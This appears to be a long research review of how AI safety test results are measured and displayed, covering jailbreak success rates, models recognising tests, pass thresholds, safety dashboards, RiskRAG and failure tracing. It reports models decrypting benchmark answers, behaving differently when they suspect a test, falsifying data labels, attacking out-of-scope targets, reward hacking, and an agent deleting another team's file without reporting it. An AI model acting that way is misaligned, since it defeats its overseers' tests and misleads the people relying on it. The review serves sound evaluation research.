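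For the same reason, readers can't convert a success rate for one number of attempts into a rate for another. In Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, the estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's single-attempt rate would be about 0.6% if attempts against it were independent and equally likely to succeed, but 8.5% if each attack either always worked or never did. OpenAI avoids this problem by charting the results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

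The same system card gives Astra a 99.79% success rate at resisting prompt injections in OpenAI's own tests. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 8.5%, because OpenAI averaged its result over single queries and used different attacks. Two operators who each saw only one of these figures would form very different impressions of the model.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Readers often want to know which of two models is safer, or whether a repair worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often can't show this, even when each rate is counted accurately.

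They first distinguish a test result, such as "65% of these attacks succeeded on model A and 40% on model B", from a conclusion, such as "model B is safer", which is a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet. To support that conclusion, the testers have to define the wider set of attacks that their sample represents, including the attacker's goals and resources, what counts as success and how repeated attempts are combined.

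Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that the tests measure them accurately. Their analogy for a failure of coherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. More patients would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fair.

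In one of their examples, Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, while a rival method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each prompt, and software picked the one most likely to be harmful for the judge to label. GCG got one response per prompt. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being unsafe, 392 independent responses would include at least one unsafe one 98% of the time. A fairer test would have let GCG use the best of 392 attempts too.

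Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models to find out what caused the high rate. When they counted single responses, about 20% succeeded under almost all the settings that Huang and colleagues had varied. The success rate rose when they counted the best of 49 responses and used settings that made the responses more varied. More variety lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for others. Those other prompts hardly affect the single-response rate, but they can raise the best-of-49 rate a lot because a small chance of success on each attempt adds up over 49 attempts.

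They also tested whether jailbreaks work better than repeating the same prompt. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful prompts without any jailbreak and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the prompts, the judge labelled at least one response as a success. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods with about the same number of attempts. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap is imprecise, but a developer who repaired the model against the lower-scoring methods might be working on the wrong problem.

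Determined attackers try many times and keep the best result, so for them a best-of-392 rate seems more realistic than a single-response rate. But a fair comparison would still give both methods the same number of attempts, rather than giving one method 392 and the other a single attempt.

A comparison with equal attempts can still be invalid if it doesn't measure what it claims to. Some of the 160 "harmful" prompts asked for information that companies' policies don't prohibit, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been ordinary, permitted answers.

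The judge can also make different mistakes on different models. In an example from the paper, two models each give unsafe responses 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of the first model's unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. The first model would then wrongly appear safer. Something similar has happened with real models. Another research team found that its judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

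The choice of prompts can also favour a newer model. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. If two equally robust models each fail on a different 10% of prompts, and testers keep only the prompts that defeated the old model, the old model fails on all of them and the new one on very few. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models' low scores were expected for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which helps to show that Astra learned more than the attacks in its training but doesn't remove the bias in the comparison with older models.

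When the conditions fail, a report can still record how many attacks succeeded, on which prompts, under which settings and according to which judge. A confirmed unsafe response also proves that the failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red teaming is meant to show this, which doesn't require a rate. A single transcript in which a model gives dangerous instructions can justify a repair. But readers can't use the report's numbers to rank models or attack methods, or to claim that a repair reduced the risk by a particular percentage. If the testers saved every response, someone may be able to apply a common counting rule and judge later. Otherwise, they usually have to run the tests again.

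### When the model recognises the test

These calculations depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use, but recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a particular web search benchmark and decrypted the answers, which made its search ability look better than it was. A model that recognises a safety test could behave more cautiously than usual.

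OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In the Astra card, OpenAI says a test on which the model reasons this way can be treated much like one whose questions the model saw during training. This is a strong concession, because a developer would normally give little weight to a good score on questions the model had already seen.

The system cards of autumn 2026 and their outside testers measure recognition in different ways.

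| Model | Where testers looked | Share with signs of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in tests by Apollo Research, an outside tester | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model's internal activity in Anthropic's automated audits | 43% |

The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical reading of the model's system card. It counts only transcripts in which a judge linked the model's recognition of a test to something it chose to do. The equivalent figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI's trend is similar. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more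 signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

A model's written reasoning probably shows only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model's awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable as training continues. If a model writes less often that it is being tested, it could therefore be recognising fewer tests or leaving more of them unmentioned.

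Suppose 1% of a model's test responses are unsafe, and the model recognises half of the prompts as tests. If it behaves well on that half only because it recognises them, its failure rate on the other half is 2%. If it silently recognises 90% of the prompts, its failure rate on the rest is 10%. The confidence interval around the original 1% doesn't account for this error, however many prompts the testers use.

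Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval for Astra is narrow, from about 0.11% to 0.27%. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for its work.

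Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and developers can try to measure whether it does. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, became modestly more common, while the effects on other tests were limited. Anthropic took this as some evidence that Opus 4.6 might assist misuse more often in real use than it did in tests. It also offered a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model notices misuse, in which case the model would be just as suspicious of a real criminal.

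OpenAI tried a simpler check on its coding simulation, leaving out every task in which either model wrote about being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% in the full comparison. This is evidence that the improvement isn't explained by models recognizing a test and writing about it. They could still have recognized tests without writing about them, which might explain the improvement, and the remaining tasks may differ in other ways from the ones OpenAI left out.

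Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulation. When its instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked software projects outside the scope of its task in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit restriction, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it knows are fake, these failures are weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But models from other developers have taken harmful actions after wrongly deciding that part of a real environment was simulated, so dismissing the failures would be unwise.

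cheema's main complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This seems fair. A rate of 43% is alarming if the model becomes much more careful when it recognises a test, and nearly harmless if it behaves the same way regardless. A report should give failure rates separately for tests with and without signs of recognition, and the results of any experiment that suppresses recognition.

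More realistic tests should also help. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests 99.72% of the time, and much less often when the company recreated real conversations. For Astra, OpenAI also showed another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The simulation was therefore fairly convincing, at least to that judge. If the tested model was less convinced, a low failure rate in the simulation is weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks it is unobserved.

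### Stating a pass threshold

Under the dashboard's rule, a model is safe if fewer than 5% of its responses are unsafe. The rule doesn't account for uncertainty, the judge's errors or the number of attempts, so two honest testers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite verdicts.

A usable threshold should apply to the true rate, not just the measured one. With 941 responses and a limit of 5%, the developer could pass the model if the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is below 5%, and fail it if the lower end is above 5%. The model would then pass with 33 or fewer unsafe responses and fail with 61 or more. Anything from 34 to 60, including the dashboard's 42, would be undecided. The developer should say in advance how it will handle an undecided result, such as by running a larger test or releasing the model with extra filters.

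This rule often fails models whose true rate is just below the limit. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 84% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4% only about a quarter of the time. A developer can reduce these failures by using more prompts. Dropping the interval would also reduce them, but a model with a true rate slightly above 5% would then pass almost half the time.

The limit should depend on the harm. A 5% rate may be tolerable for mildly bad advice but not for detailed help with weapons. Lower limits need larger tests. Even if the model gives no unsafe responses, the upper end of the interval falls below 1% only after 381 prompts, and below 0.1% only after 3,838. Each important hazard category needs its own limit and enough prompts to test it.

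The developer should state the limit together with the settings needed to repeat the test, such as the filters, the judge and the number of attempts per prompt. The statement should also include:

- whether anyone used the prompts during training or repair
- whether the attacker can adapt
- whether the limit applies before or after correction for the judge's errors
- how the developer will treat missing verdicts and signs that the model recognised the test

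A fully specified limit for an attack test might be that attackers succeed on fewer than 5% of requests within 15 adaptive attempts, with the product's filters on and a person confirming each success. Without these conditions, "an attack success rate below 5%" could describe a much easier test.

The developer should decide all of this before seeing the results and report every attempt. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% has only about a 2% chance of passing the 941-response test on a single attempt. If the developer repeats the test with ten fresh sets of prompts and publishes only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about one in six.

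## Which visual summaries help operators understand risk?

Operators probably learn most from a display that shows the failure rate and its uncertainty for each hazard category and lets them read the responses behind each rate. This advice rests mainly on arithmetic and general research about charts, because few researchers have tested safety displays on the people who use them.

### From overview to transcript

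Sun and colleagues designed the TrustVis page to show overall scores first, then hazard categories, then examples of unsafe responses. Operators can use each level to answer a different question.

| Level | The operator's question | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Is this model worth considering for my product? | Drop it or look further |
| Category | Does the model fail at things my users will ask for? | Choose filters, restrict tools or add instructions |
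| Single transcript | What would a user have received, and do I agree that it was unsafe? | Judge how serious the failure is, or dispute the label |

Operators can use each level to correct the one above it. The category scores show Vicuna-7b's weakness on sexual content, which an overall score would hide. But human reviewers agreed with only 83.3% of the judges' unsafe verdicts in that category, so an operator who reads six of the responses judged unsafe should expect to disagree with about one verdict.

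*JailbreakLens* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool with linked levels of detail for people who test models against jailbreaks. The user chooses a set of harmful questions and a set of jailbreak templates. The software combines every question with every template, sends the resulting prompts to the model being tested, and uses a language model to sort the responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. One view summarises the results. Another places responses with similar meanings close together, so that the user can read them, correct wrong labels and add criteria for particular questions. The user can also edit a single prompt and send it again to check an explanation.

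The four labels show partial refusals separately, which a safe-or-unsafe chart cannot do. In a partial refusal, a model may lecture the user about ethics and then provide the forbidden content anyway. An operator who sees many partial refusals knows to read some of them before trusting the headline rate.

At its lower levels, JailbreakLens helps users work out which parts and keywords of a prompt make a jailbreak succeed. This is mostly useful to developers, and Feng and colleagues name specialists in model security as their intended users. Most operators would find the summary and the responses more useful.

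*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from real conversations, so it is closer to an operator's situation. It is designed to find jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, which rarely appear in published test sets. It is meant for collections such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has one million conversations. The user filters out harmless conversations, looks at groups of similar ones among the rest, reads how one conversation developed, and then compares a single message with 666 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected. Reading whole conversations matters because some attacks unfold over many messages, and a list of unsafe responses would show only the last step.

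Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is the main current example that anyone can use. In December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Visitors can start from a risk area, a benchmark or a model. Four of the nine risk areas are catastrophic, such as chemical weapons and loss of control, and five are general, such as security and bias. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), one purpose is to help businesses weigh the risks of deploying particular models.

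The tracker's home page shows three rates for each of the newest models, and an operator could easily compare them wrongly.

| Model | Rates on its summary card |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical misuse 1.4%, biological misuse 2.9%, reward hacking 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical misuse 5.7%, biological misuse 6.2%, reward hacking 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Reward hacking 18.6%, sycophancy 17.0%, dark patterns 30.7% |

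Reward hacking means cheating on a task, for example by fooling the program that scores it. Only this rate appears on all three cards. Someone who glances at the cards could conclude that Hydrogen is many times more dangerous than Neon, even though two of its three numbers come from different tests. The units also differ. The chemical and biological rates are the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, while the reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated. None of the rates has an uncertainty interval.

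Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, so an operator can't check a rate by reading all the questions and responses used to calculate it. The company could still publish a few retired questions with the responses they received.

### Counts against rates

The results of the TrustVis attacks on Llama 2 7B show how an obvious chart can mislead. A bar chart of successful attacks by category would show 215 for non-violent crime, 126 for violent crime, one to three for each of five other categories, and none for the rest. An operator would naturally conclude that the model is weakest on non-violent crime and nearly perfect on hate and self-harm.

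Neither conclusion follows, because the bars mostly reflect how many prompts the testers used in each category.

A better chart shows the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded. In the version below, the circle is the measured rate, the line is its 95% interval, and the counts are on the right.

```
                        0%                       50%                      100%
Violent crimes                                        [---o--]                 126 of 187
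Non-violent crimes                                     [-o--]                  215 of 324
Self-harm                                     [---------------------------o    3 of 3
Sex crimes                               [--------------------------------o    2 of 2
Hate                                     [--------------------------------o    2 of 2
Intellectual property             [---------------------------------------o    1 of 1
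Indiscriminate weapons            [---------------------------------------o    1 of 1
Child exploitation      not tested
Specialised advice      not tested
Privacy                 not tested
Sexual content          not tested
```

The two crime categories are now almost level, at 67% and 66%. Self-harm is at 100%, but its interval starts at 44%, so the operator can see that every attack worked and that three prompts are far too few to estimate a rate. Privacy is marked as untested so that it isn't mistaken for a perfect score. Sun and colleagues' table has no row for sexual content, and its other rows account for all 520 prompts, so the attack test evidently didn't cover it.

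Even this chart omits how many attempts the attacks took. The three self-harm successes needed 35.33 attempts on average, with a median of 8. That makes 106 attempts in total, so one of the three prompts must have needed at least 90. This matters to an operator who limits how often a user can retry. A second chart could show the share of prompts on which the attack had succeeded after one, five, 20 and 50 attempts.

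### Bars with intervals

Bars work well for comparing a handful of rates, as long as the axis starts at zero. Adding intervals shows the uncertainty in each rate, but many readers, including experts, misinterpret them. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Sarah Belia and colleagues asked published researchers to move two averages with error bars until the difference between them was just statistically significant. They concluded from 473 responses that many researchers had severe misconceptions about error bars.

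Two models can differ measurably in safety even when their intervals overlap, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose model A gives 42 unsafe responses and model B gives 66, on 941 prompts each. Their intervals, 3.3% to 6.0% and 5.6% to 8.8%, overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference between the models is about 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, which excludes zero. A chart for an operator choosing between the models should plot that difference.

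Showing an average as a bar can also distort judgement. George Newman and Brian Scholl (2012) found that people who saw an average displayed this way considered values inside the bar more likely than values equally far above its top. They called this the within-the-bar bias. If this bias applies to failure rates, readers will give too little weight to the upper half of the interval, which matters most for safety. A dot with a line through it avoids the problem because it shades neither side of the average.

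Very different rates are also hard to show on one axis. In the tracker's reward hacking test, rates ranged from 0.8% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 62.8% for the worst. On a chart that covers this range, Astra's rate looks identical to GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%. That is reasonable if the tests are too small to separate the two, and a close-up of the lowest rates would be useful only with uncertainty intervals.

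### Heat maps of hazard by attack type

A heat map is a grid in which colour represents a rate. With hazard categories down the side and attack types across the top, it can show that a model resists role-play attacks on every topic but fails on privacy when the request is in another language. A bar chart of hazard categories would hide this weakness by averaging across attack types. The operator can respond with a filter for that weakness.

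When software divides the prompts among too many cells, chance alone can produce a pattern. Suppose a tool spreads 960 prompts evenly over 12 hazard categories and eight attack types, which puts ten prompts in each of 96 cells, and the model fails 5% of the time in every cell. On average, about 58 cells would show a failure rate of 0%, 30 would show 10%, and eight would show 20% or more. An operator would see those eight cells in red and might spend weeks on filters for them, even though the model is no weaker there than anywhere else.

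If a colour scale changes from green to red at 5%, cells at 4.9% and 5.1% look like opposites, while 5.1% and 60% look the same. A gradual scale from pale to dark is safer, and people who can't tell red from green can read it. Each cell should also contain its counts, such as "1 of 10". The designer should hatch cells with too few prompts and leave untested ones blank, since pale shading would make them look like good results.

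### Radar charts

A radar chart has one axis for each category, arranged like the spokes of a wheel, with a line joining the model's scores. Readers can recognise the compact shape at a glance, but its area depends on the order of the axes.

A supplier could make a product look safer on a radar chart by reordering the categories. For example, a model might have a safety score of 100 in three categories and 20 in the other three. If the high and low scores alternate around the chart, the shape is a thin star. If the three high scores are next to each other, the shape's area is about twice as large, even though the scores are the same.

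Radar charts also make small failure rates hard to see, and these are usually the ones that matter. Vicuna-7b's safety rates in the TrustVis tests ranged from 84.8% to 100%, so they would look almost circular on a radar chart that starts at zero. The points for hate and specialised advice would differ by less than 2% of the axis length, although the judges labelled 3.1% of responses unsafe in one category and 1.4% in the other. A sorted row of unsafe rates takes little more space and shows this difference clearly.

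### Scatter plots of similar failures

Safety tools also draw maps in which each point is a prompt, a response or a conversation. The software converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compresses these lists into two dimensions so that similar texts are usually close together.

These maps help operators find problems that span several hazard categories. For example, 40 failures about medicine doses might be spread over self-harm, specialised advice and illegal substances, and look minor in each. On a map they may form one visible cluster, which lets the operator check whether they are a single problem that one repair would solve. JailbreakHunter's map also includes known jailbreak prompts, so a suspicious conversation far from all of them may be a new kind of attack.

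But compression distorts distances, so two clusters that look far apart may be close in the original numbers. The horizontal and vertical positions usually have no meaning of their own. A refusal and a dangerous answer about the same chemical may lie side by side because they share most of their vocabulary. The operator should read a random sample of a cluster's transcripts before acting on it.

Cluster size is also easy to misread. In a planned test, a large cluster may only mean that the testers wrote many similar prompts. In a map of real conversations, cluster size depends on how the conversations were filtered. Jin and colleagues point out that the public collections come with labels from OpenAI's moderation software. If a user selects conversations by those labels, the map will omit any harm the software missed.

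### Trends across versions

A line connecting results from one version to the next can show whether an update made the product safer or less safe, but only if the prompts, the judge, the number of attempts and the filters stayed the same. The tracker's change log mentions "Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0". If a designer joined results from versions 1 and 2 of a benchmark, the line might show a rise or fall that had nothing to do with the models. Breaking the line wherever the test changes would prevent this, and rerunning the new test on the old model would be even better.

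A line chart can also mislead by connecting different products. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, dated 12 November 2026, with a reward hacking rate of 18.6%, and Gemini 4 Neon, dated 18 November, with a rate of 8.0%. A line through Google's releases would show the rate falling by more than half in six days, but a company still running Hydrogen would be no safer. Separate lines for each product would be more useful to that company.

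Summaries of industry-wide trends need particular care because they can obscure how safe the models are. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises safety by the share of models whose refusal rates pass a threshold. In one test with harmful biological requests, 35% of models refused fewer than 50% of the prompts. In another, 35% refused fewer than 20%. Both results would appear as identical 35% bars, though the second represents much weaker safeguards. This kind of summary can also hide progress. If every model rose from refusing 50% of harmful requests to refusing 79%, the share above an 80% threshold would still be zero.

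### Single grades

A single grade suits a quick yes-or-no decision, but it can't show which failures produced it. Two models can both earn a "B" when one is slightly weak everywhere and the other is excellent except on self-harm. An operator who runs a counselling service may find only the first acceptable.

The most prominent number in a visual summary may not measure safety. On Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' reports into trading cards, the headline figure on the GPT-6 Astra card is "CAP 99", a capability score. The site also invites visitors to compare safety evidence, but someone who sees only a picture of the card could mistake 99 for an overall quality score.

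People also drop the definition of a grade or average as they repeat it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in "just 0.8% of scenarios". The figure is actually the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the test's 25 scenarios. As a share of scenarios, 0.8% would be only a fifth of one scenario.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate of 62.8% could mean that it cheated in almost every run of 16 scenarios and never in the other nine, or that it cheated in about five runs out of eight in every scenario. In the first case, an operator might find a safe use for the model among the nine scenarios where it never cheated, but in the second case there would be no safe scenario to choose.

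Faisal also describes one of the failures, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent then finished without reporting the deletion. An operator who wants an agent to manage files can learn more from that example than from the average, so a grade should link to the categories and transcripts behind it.

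### Severity-by-likelihood matrices

Many companies present risks in a matrix, with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and colours from green to red. The matrix includes severity, which a failure rate leaves out, but it can rank risks in the wrong order.

A hypothetical risk matrix has three bands each for likelihood and severity. Medium likelihood is 1% to 10% a year, and medium severity is a loss of $10,000 to $1 million. A risk with medium likelihood and medium severity is amber, and one with low likelihood and medium severity is green.

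| Risk | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | $11,000 | $121 | Amber |
| B | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Amber |
| C | 0.9% | $900,000 | $8,100 | Green |

Risks A and B have the same colour, although B is about 670 times as large as A. Risk C looks less urgent than A but is about 67 times as large. An operator who works through the amber cells first would deal with A before C.

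Louis Anthony Cox examined these faults mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than 10%. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, he concluded, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Language models fit this description quite well, because mildly bad advice is common and serious help with a weapon, which could be catastrophic, is rare.

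Test results also don't fit the likelihood axis, because a failure rate on prompts written to provoke failures doesn't measure how likely failures are in real use. The unit of time or use affects how common a failure seems. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would happen about 20 times a month in a product with two million monthly conversations.

A matrix can still prompt staff to discuss how bad each failure would be, but a short list works better for setting priorities. For each failure, the list can give a range for the estimated number per month, a plain description of the worst plausible result, and the evidence for both. If severity can't sensibly be expressed in money, the list should keep frequency and severity separate so the operator can weigh them.

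### How RiskRAG builds a report

The fullest evidence from readers concerns RiskRAG, software that drafts the risk section of a model card. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) started with a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 461,000 models had cards, but only 14% of the cards had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's. Removing the copies left 2,672 distinct sections.

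To decide what a better report should look like, the team reviewed eight papers and then held design sessions with 16 AI developers. Each session lasted 40 minutes. The developers commented on a model card and considered whether they would use the model in a chatbot that helps to filter job applicants. The team revised its draft after each of five rounds and ended with five requirements. A risk report should:

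- cover different types of risk that are specific to the model
- present the risks in a structured way that is easy to understand
- connect them to particular real-world uses
- offer ways to reduce them that readers can act on
- put them in order of priority

One of the developers asked for a quick summary, perhaps a diagram, with more detail below it, because people have short attention spans. Sun and colleagues chose a similar design for TrustVis.

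To fill in the report, RiskRAG converts the description of a new model into an embedding and finds the most similar model cards and entries in a public database of 649 AI incidents. The language model GPT-4o extracts the risks from these texts, rewrites them in a standard form and sorts them by type. Another program suggests likely uses of the model, and RiskRAG matches each risk to the uses it could affect. RiskRAG also searches the similar model cards for ways to reduce the risks. A risk gets a higher priority if it affects more uses or has already caused harm in a recorded incident.

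The report is an informed list of what has gone wrong with similar models. The process doesn't test the model itself, so the report can suggest what to test but can't replace test results. The priority rule is also crude, because a catastrophic risk that affects one use can rank below a minor nuisance that affects four. Rao and colleagues call the rule a simple initial method and warn that a biased incident database would distort it.

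The team checked RiskRAG's retrieval against 215 of the most downloaded cards with risk sections. Recall is the share of a card's risks that RiskRAG found. Precision is the share of the risks RiskRAG found that were on the card.

| Similar cards retrieved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 75% |
| 15 | 15% | 78% |

With the team's choice of ten cards, RiskRAG found three-quarters of the listed risks, but four out of five of its suggestions were not on the card. Many of these may have been real risks that the card's writer had left out. In a manual check of ten popular models, most of the retrieved risks were relevant, and a later step removes some of the irrelevant ones. But the researchers judged relevance themselves, and RiskRAG once listed creating misleading images as a risk for a model that could only describe images. Somebody who knows the model should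 edit the list before an operator sees it.

### Preference, comprehension and decisions

Rao and colleagues ran two studies that compared RiskRAG's reports with the risk sections of the original cards. In the first, 50 AI developers considered a text model for a hiring chatbot and wrote an email asking a manager to approve it. They rated both kinds of report. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for describing photographs or transcribing broadcasts. They first chose from short descriptions, then read an account of a relevant real incident and a risk report, and could then change their choice. Each participant did this once with a RiskRAG report and once with original cards.

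The studies measured preference most directly. In the first, 74% of the developers preferred RiskRAG. In the second, 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals preferred it. The second study included only 38 developers, so the 95% confidence interval for the 58% is about 42% to 72%, and this result alone doesn't show that most developers would prefer RiskRAG. Some participants liked the coloured grid because it let them spot the main risks quickly. Others found it hard to learn or wanted fuller explanations in words. One designer thought "the ideal would be a combination of both".

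The evidence on comprehension is more mixed. In the first study, developers rated the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. RiskRAG scored much higher than the original cards for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 compared with 3.40) and for giving clear ways to reduce them (4.08 compared with 3.08). Its gains for ease of understanding (4.17 compared with 3.75) and relevance to the task (4.27 compared with 4.04) were small enough to be due to chance. Rao and colleagues wrote that the reports met all five requirements, but the comparison supports this less well for understanding and relevance than for the others. The ratings also show only whether readers felt they understood the reports.

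The second study has a better measure. Three of the researchers scored participants' written reasons for their choice, counting the risks and remedies they mentioned and rating the quality of the argument. Developers did significantly better with RiskRAG on all three scores, and designers on risks and quality. Media professionals' explanations also improved, but not significantly. This suggests many readers took in more of the relevant information and used it. It doesn't show that they understood it correctly, since a reader can repeat an irrelevant risk from a report.

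Neither study measured whether readers made better decisions. The second deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks, so there was no right answer. In two groups, slightly more participants changed their choice after reading RiskRAG, though a changed choice isn't necessarily a better one. The shares were 82% versus 76% among developers, a difference of about two people, and 70% versus 62% among designers, a difference of about three.

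Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a sign of more careful thinking. Some participants' comments support this interpretation, but the difference between the reports was not statistically significant. Participants in both conditions also read about a harmful incident at the same stage, which could itself have reduced their confidence.

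RiskRAG's reports listed more risks than the original cards, added remedies and arranged everything in a grid. Because the content and layout changed together, the studies can't show whether the grid helped. The same text in a plain list might have worked just as well.

Other visual tools have weaker evidence. Feng and colleagues developed the requirements for JailbreakLens with two security engineers and two doctoral students over eight months, then evaluated the tool with a case study, two technical tests and expert interviews. Jin and colleagues interviewed four AI researchers about their requirements and evaluated JailbreakHunter with case studies and more expert interviews. The usability evaluation of TrustVis consisted of counting clicks. Experts can point out missing features and confusing labels, but their approval is weak evidence that a product manager with only 20 minutes would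 read the same display correctly.

A stronger study would ask operators questions with known answers. Researchers could show half the operators the bar chart of successful attacks on Llama 2 7B and the other half the chart of rates with intervals. They could ask in which of the two crime categories the model is weaker, and how well it resists attacks on privacy. The right answers are that the results show no clear difference between the categories and that nobody tested privacy.

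## How are failures traced to their causes?

A chart can show that a model fails on privacy more often than on fraud, but it doesn't show a developer what to repair. Suppose a judge flags a company's helpdesk assistant for giving a caller an employee's home address. At least four different faults could have led to this flag.

| Possible cause | What went wrong | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
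| Missing training examples | The model saw few examples of refusing such requests in the caller's language | Make the same request in other languages |
| Misread context | The model took a stranger for a member of the personnel department | Repeat the request with the caller's identity stated clearly |
| Badly scoped tool | The staff directory returned home addresses with every search, though the assistant needed only work numbers | Read what the tool returned |
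| Wrong judge label | The address belonged to the company's public office | Have a person read the response |

Retraining might supply the missing examples, but it would not change the directory, and it would be wasted effort if the judge was wrong. To find the cause, testers can group similar failures, read the record of what an agent did, or examine the model's internal activity. Each approach produces a hypothesis that still has to be tested.

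### Grouping similar failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for a model's failures and sorts them into recurring types, called "failure modes". The search starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong. A language model then writes new questions, either on a topic unlike those already covered (a macro step) or by changing a detail of an earlier question, such as a name, to see whether the failure recurs (a micro step). It can run code or search the web to find the right answer.

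Each new question becomes a branch of the one it grew from. To decide which question to build on next, the software calculates a score for each candidate:

score = failures ÷ attempts + β × √(ln(attempts from the parent) ÷ attempts)

The first part favours questions whose variants often cause failures, the second favours questions that the software has tried less often, and β sets the balance between them. In an invented example with β = 0.5, the software has made 35 attempts from one parent, 30 with question A (12 failures) and 5 with question B (1 failure). A scores 0.40 + 0.17 = 0.57 and B scores 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, so the software tries B next, although B's failure rate so far is half of A's.

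Across 12 models and five benchmarks, error rates on the new questions ranged from 31% to 90%, partly because the search heads towards failures.

Next, the software groups the failures. Another language model describes what was wrong with each answer, and the software makes an embedding of the question and this description together, because comparing only the questions would mostly group them by topic. HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, then finds dense groups of embeddings and leaves out isolated ones as noise.

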